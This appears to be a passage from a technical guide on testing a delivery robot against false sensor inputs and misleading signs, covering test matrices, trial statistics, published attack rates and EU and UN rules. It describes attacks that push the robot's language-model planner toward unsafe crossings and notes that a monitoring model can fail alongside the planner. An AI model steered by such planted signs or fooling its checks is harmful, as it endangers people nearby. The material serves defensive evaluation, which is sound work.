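Whether a detector's threshold is acceptable also depends on the planner, the obstacle detectors and the stopping rules, so the engineer has to test the detector together with them before the robot goes into service.

The engineer tests each claim in the trust map by making two inputs disagree by a known amount. They record how far the estimate moves, how the robot's action changes, how long the alarm takes to trigger, and where the robot ends up.

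### From a claim to a test

According to the trust map, LiDAR map matches can contradict a false GPS position. The engineer should write down the expected results before testing this, because almost any outcome can be made to look acceptable afterwards. The table gives predictions for a constant sideways GPS error, using the filter settings and policy described earlier. It assumes that five LiDAR matches arrive for every GPS reading and that each match removes 30% of the error.

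| Place and GPS error | Shift in the estimate | Change in action | Time to alarm | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the shopfronts, 0.5 m | At most about 0.06 m | Hardly any | No alarm | On the pavement |
| Beside the shopfronts, 2 m | None at first, because the gate rejects GPS | Slows down | 3 s | Waiting on the pavement |
| Open square, 0.5 m | Approaches 0.5 m | Drifts sideways | No alarm | At the kerb, unless the robot detects the pavement edge |
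| Open square, 2 m | None at first, because the gate rejects GPS | Slows down | At the first comparison with wheel and inertial data | Waiting on the pavement |

In the square, the smaller error is more dangerous because it stays below the policy's one-metre limit. If the engineer tried only the 2-metre error, the robot would pass. Each threshold therefore needs tests just below and just above it, with both growing and constant errors.

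Testers need to record the four results separately. Even an alarm after 2 seconds is too late if the robot has already entered the road. A large shift in the estimate may be harmless today but become dangerous when a software update makes the robot use that estimate to decide when to open the lid.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends that, for attacks on the planner, success at the planning stage be reported separately from success in the final physical state. Suppose a misleading board makes the planner propose crossing in 40 of 100 trials, but the program that checks its actions stops all but 2. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against the planner and 2% of the time against the robot. The 2% rate is the one that matters for safety that day, but the 40% rate shows how much the robot's safety depends on the checking program, and therefore on the obstacle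 detector that program uses.

The survey also advises evaluators to record whether a monitor is independent of what it monitors. A language model that judges the planner's output may fail on the same sign as the planner if the planner runs on the same model or both receive the same false description of the scene.

### A matrix of disagreements

The matrix below covers the decisions that could do the most harm. Each row starts with an ordinary fault, because a robot that fails in low sunlight needs to be fixed before anyone studies attacks on it.

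| Decision | Ordinary fault | One false input | Two false inputs | Dangerous final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pavement | Wheels slip on wet leaves | GPS error that grows slowly | GPS and wheel encoders that agree on a wrong position | Robot in the road |
| Enter a driveway | Glare in the camera | Car hidden from the camera | Car hidden from the camera and LiDAR | Robot in the car's path |
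| Respond to a sign | Misread lettering | Board that says the way is clear | The same board, with the car hidden from the camera | Robot in the car's path |
| Finish crossing a road | Inertial data stops | False obstacle on LiDAR | False obstacle on both detectors | Robot stranded in traffic |
| Open the lid | GPS position lags behind | GPS shows the customer's address | GPS and LiDAR both show that address | Lid opens in the wrong place |

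The trust map has eight inputs, which make 28 pairs. Testing every input and every pair in four places would take 144 tests, even before the engineer varied the size or timing of the errors. A simulator can run them all, but for physical trials the engineer should choose the pairs that share a part, such as a power line, and the pairs whose agreement the policy treats as proof.

The robot will probably fail some tests in which two sensors give false readings. If the camera and LiDAR both miss a car, for example, the policy has no remaining evidence of it. The engineer should then work out how an attacker could cause both errors. One device that affects both sensors is a much greater concern than two attacks that need separate equipment and exact timing.

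Every row also needs runs without any interference, to show how often the robot completes the task and how often it stops needlessly.

Adaptive attacks require a different kind of test, in which a tester who had no part in the design receives the settings, thresholds and policy. The tester may change the attack after each attempt in simulation, then stops changing it and tries it in scenes that were not used to develop it. The tester should have time to try several kinds of attack. The adaptive tests of the defence that compares a robot's arm with its image covered only one patch design.

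This test measures how much effort an attack takes. For example, a tester with full documentation might spend ten working days and find no dangerous attack that uses one false input. That result isn't a failure rate, and a more skilled tester might have found such an attack with one more day.

### From recordings to a closed area

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* proposes three levels of evaluation: standard simulators, tests of whether digital attacks still work under realistic sensing, and trials with a complete robot. For the delivery robot, it makes sense to begin with recorded journeys, which require fewer resources than any of these.

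| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Shifts in the estimate, missed objects, time to alarm | Where the robot would end up |
| Simulation | Final states over thousands of runs, including collisions | Whether a real sensor would accept the false signal |
| Hardware on a bench | Real sensor responses, delays, and the effect of lost data | The full effect of movement |
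| Supervised trials in a closed area | The whole chain from input to final state | Rare failures, or every street and season |

A recording stays the same whatever the robot decides. If false GPS data makes the software steer left, the next recorded image still comes from the original path. An engineer can use the recording to find when the steering command changed, but needs a simulator to see what happens next.

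According to the survey, simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and how a robot makes a safety stop. The engineer should therefore repeat some of the simulated cases at the next stage and compare the results. If the results differ as much as they did between simulated and real camera attacks in *Phantom Menace*, the engineer should give little weight to simulated passes for the camera until someone explains the difference.

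On the bench, the robot's wheels turn but its body stays still. The encoders register movement and the inertial unit does not, and this disagreement may trigger an alarm. To test other inputs, the engineer has to supply inertial data that matches the encoder readings. The engineer should also run one test without that data to check that the alarm works.

Physical trials can injure people if the attack succeeds. The survey recommends safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. For the driveway test, a soft dummy car can replace a real one. The emergency stop should cut power to the wheels without relying on any software under test. Low speed makes the trials safer but changes braking distances and how long errors have to build up, so the engineer should increase the speed in steps once the slow trials succeed.

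Broadcasting false satellite signals could mislead receivers outside the test area, and many countries forbid it without permission. The engineer can insert false positions in software during driving trials and test the receiver separately in a shielded room.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot completes 20 attack trials without a dangerous action. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit

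p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean trials, the limit is about 14%. This is a one-sided 95% confidence limit, which means that if the true rate were any higher, 20 clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit for RIPA's 20 harmless commands comes from the same calculation.

| Trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
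| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

About 300 clean trials bring the limit down to about 1%. At five minutes each, they take 25 hours, which is practical for a few important decisions but not for all 144 combinations. Simulated trials do not lower the limit for physical failures. A robot with 290 clean simulated trials and 10 clean physical ones still has a limit of 26%.

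The engineer must choose the number of trials in advance. A plan that allows one failure needs about 470 trials to reach the same 1% limit. Repeating a failed test until the robot passes invalidates the result. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if the manufacturer may try ten times, the chance of at least one such set is about 40%. The count restarts after a repair because the earlier trials tested a different version.

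The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. If the engineer shows the planner ten signs 30 times each, and the planner always responds to a given sign in the same way, the 300 trials give only ten independent results. If none of the ten signs works, up to 26% of similar signs might still work.

A dangerous error rate of 1% can be tolerable for an attack that few people will attempt, but not for crossing an ordinary driveway. If each robot in a fleet of 100 crosses 200 driveways a day, the fleet would make 200 dangerous errors daily at that rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 crossings without such an error, far more than anyone can stage in a closed area. The manufacturer would need recordings and simulation, then a period of service in which a person walks with each robot.

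Even a very large sample can establish an upper limit on the failure rate only for attacks like those in the sample. If one of 1,000 possible signs always sends the robot into the driveway, an engineer who tests 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it and would then report a failure rate of at most about 1%. That limit is correct for a sign chosen at random but not for one chosen by an attacker, so the acceptance test needs both random trials and an adaptive tester.

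### Reading a published success rate

Published results can help the engineer choose tests, but they rarely transfer directly to another robot. An attack that succeeded in 90% of a paper's trials may succeed more or less often on the engineer's robot.

Researchers might define a successful attack as a wrong word in a model's reply, a failed task or a collision. The same robot might have very different attack success rates on these three measures. The engineer should also look for how often the same outcome happens without an attack.

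The choice of scenes can change the figure just as much. If the researchers picked the 50 most promising scenes out of 500 and succeeded in 45, the rate is 90% for the chosen scenes but could be as low as 9% for all 500. Results are more useful when they come from scenes that the researchers did not use to design the attack. A manufacturer testing its own defence instead has an incentive to choose scenes where attacks are likely to fail.

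The model version matters because a supplier can change a hosted model without changing the robot. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* dates 30 of its 58 attack records to 2026 and notes that many recent papers are preprints whose experimental details may change. An engineer should record the exact model and prompt used in each paper, and treat a result on an older version as a reason to test the current one.

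An attack labeled "physical" may have been tested only in simulation or on recorded images. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 14 physical attacks on camera-based recognition, but its dataset column gives "real-world data" for only four. Four others list only a simulator or a game engine, and most of the rest list collections of recorded images. The column may leave out some experiments, so the engineer has to read each paper to find out whether anyone built the attack and pointed a real sensor at it.

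When a test includes a defence, the most important extra detail to report is whether the attacker knew about it. The survey of embodied agents also recommends reporting the defence's effect on normal tasks, its false stops, its delay and how often the robot recovers. A defence that reduces attack success from 60% to 5% may still be unsuitable if it takes 2 seconds to decide, because the delivery robot travels 2.8 metres in that time.

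### What the rules ask about false sensor data

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French workplace-risk body, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. The Regulation excludes vehicles covered by EU approval rules for cars and motorcycles. Those rules probably do not cover a pavement robot, so the Regulation probably applies, but the manufacturer should confirm this.

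The table pairs the requirements most relevant to false readings with evidence that the tests could supply.

| Requirement in the Machinery Regulation | Evidence for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where appropriate to the risks | Trials with false inputs and an adaptive tester |
| External radiation must not interfere with operation | Bench tests with light and radio interference |
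| The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption | Attempts to change sensor settings, and a check that the log records them |
| An autonomous machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The robot's true final position in every trial |
| An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk | Obstacle trials, since a pavement is not enclosed |
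| The remote supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and position | A check of the operator's screen while GPS is false |

None of these provisions sets a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. The manufacturer has to justify both in its risk assessment. The word "foreseeable" leaves room for argument, but GPS spoofing would be hard to call unforeseeable after years of published demonstrations.

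The rules on remote supervision may require a change to the robot's policy. They allow a supervisor only to stop or start an autonomous machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position and state, but the policy also lets the operator approve an unusual route. The manufacturer would have to establish whether that approval counts as supervision or as giving the robot a new task. Either way, the control system must perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor orders an action, so the operator's approval cannot replace the check for approaching cars.

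The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to enable recording of safety-related decisions for software-based safety systems in autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, and to keep the data for a year. Logs of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These records are meant to show compliance to authorities, so the engineer should check that they contain enough detail to reconstruct a disagreement between sensors.

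The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies its high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must add matching requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves AI safety components without equivalent rules until then. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements still apply. Both are right, but for this robot the general duty to withstand malicious attempts already covers much of the problem. The gap mainly concerns duties such as managing training data.

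ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for its installation. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where these affect safety. The standard is relevant to a robotic arm in a factory but is not intended for a delivery robot among the public, so a certificate would not show that a delivery robot can cope with false GPS signals on a pavement.

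For road vehicles, UN Regulation 155 (text on EUR-Lex) is more specific. It requires manufacturers to consider a list of threats that includes false satellite-navigation messages, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must test their security measures before approval, take measures to detect and prevent attacks, and keep data so that attacks can be investigated afterwards.

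The suggested remedies are less convincing than the list of threats. The vehicle must verify that satellite-navigation messages are authentic, but a receiver cannot do this for signals that carry no authentication. The remedy for manipulated sensor hardware is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop an attack from outside the vehicle. Comparing data from different sources is mentioned elsewhere in the text, but only as something that "could" help. Manufacturers must find another suitable measure if a listed one is insufficient.

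The list has no separate entry for misleading signs or printed patches, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. A delivery robot's maker can use the list as a starting point even if the regulation does not cover the robot. The maker should first check for a newer version, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records a UK proposal from April to amend the tables of threats and remedies.

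### Accepting, restricting or refusing the robot

The engineer and operator should agree on the criteria before testing begins. These are possible criteria for the delivery robot. The minimum of 300 applies to attack trials, and ordinary crossings need the much larger sample described above.

| Evidence | Accept | Restrict | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false input | No dangerous final state in 300 varied trials for each critical decision | Dangerous only in conditions the operator can avoid | Dangerous on ordinary routes |
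| Two false inputs | Dangerous only if an attacker separately falsifies two independent sensors | Dangerous through a shared part that the operator can protect | Dangerous through a shared part that anyone on the street can reach |
| Adaptive tester | Finds no dangerous attack with one false input in the agreed time | Finds one that a restriction reliably blocks | Finds one that no practical restriction blocks |
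| Ordinary faults | The robot reaches a safe state | Safe only in some light or weather | Dangerous on normal journeys |
| Logs | Show which inputs led to each action | Miss details that an attendant can record | Cannot explain a dangerous action |

The robot's overall verdict is its worst result in any row. If the results were averaged, a robot with an excellent record on signs could score well even though its lid opens for anyone with a GPS transmitter.

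Suppose the robot meets every acceptance criterion except one. In the open square, a half-metre GPS error puts a wheel over the kerb in 4 of 60 trials, because worn paving sometimes hides the pavement edge from both detectors. The sensible verdict is to restrict the robot to routes that avoid such squares, or to send an attendant with it.

The restriction must not depend on the input that failed. If the robot uses GPS to decide whether it is in a forbidden square, an attacker who falsifies GPS can lead it there without the software detecting a violation. A safer restriction uses routes planned at the depot that pass distinctive buildings, and makes the robot wait if it travels more than 35 metres without a LiDAR match. The engineer also has to test this restriction by trying to lure the robot into the square with false positions.

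The verdict applies only to the combination of hardware, software, settings and routes that was tested. A new LiDAR model, a retrained detector or a different planner prompt means repeating every test that depends on it. So does routine maintenance that changes the filter's noise settings.
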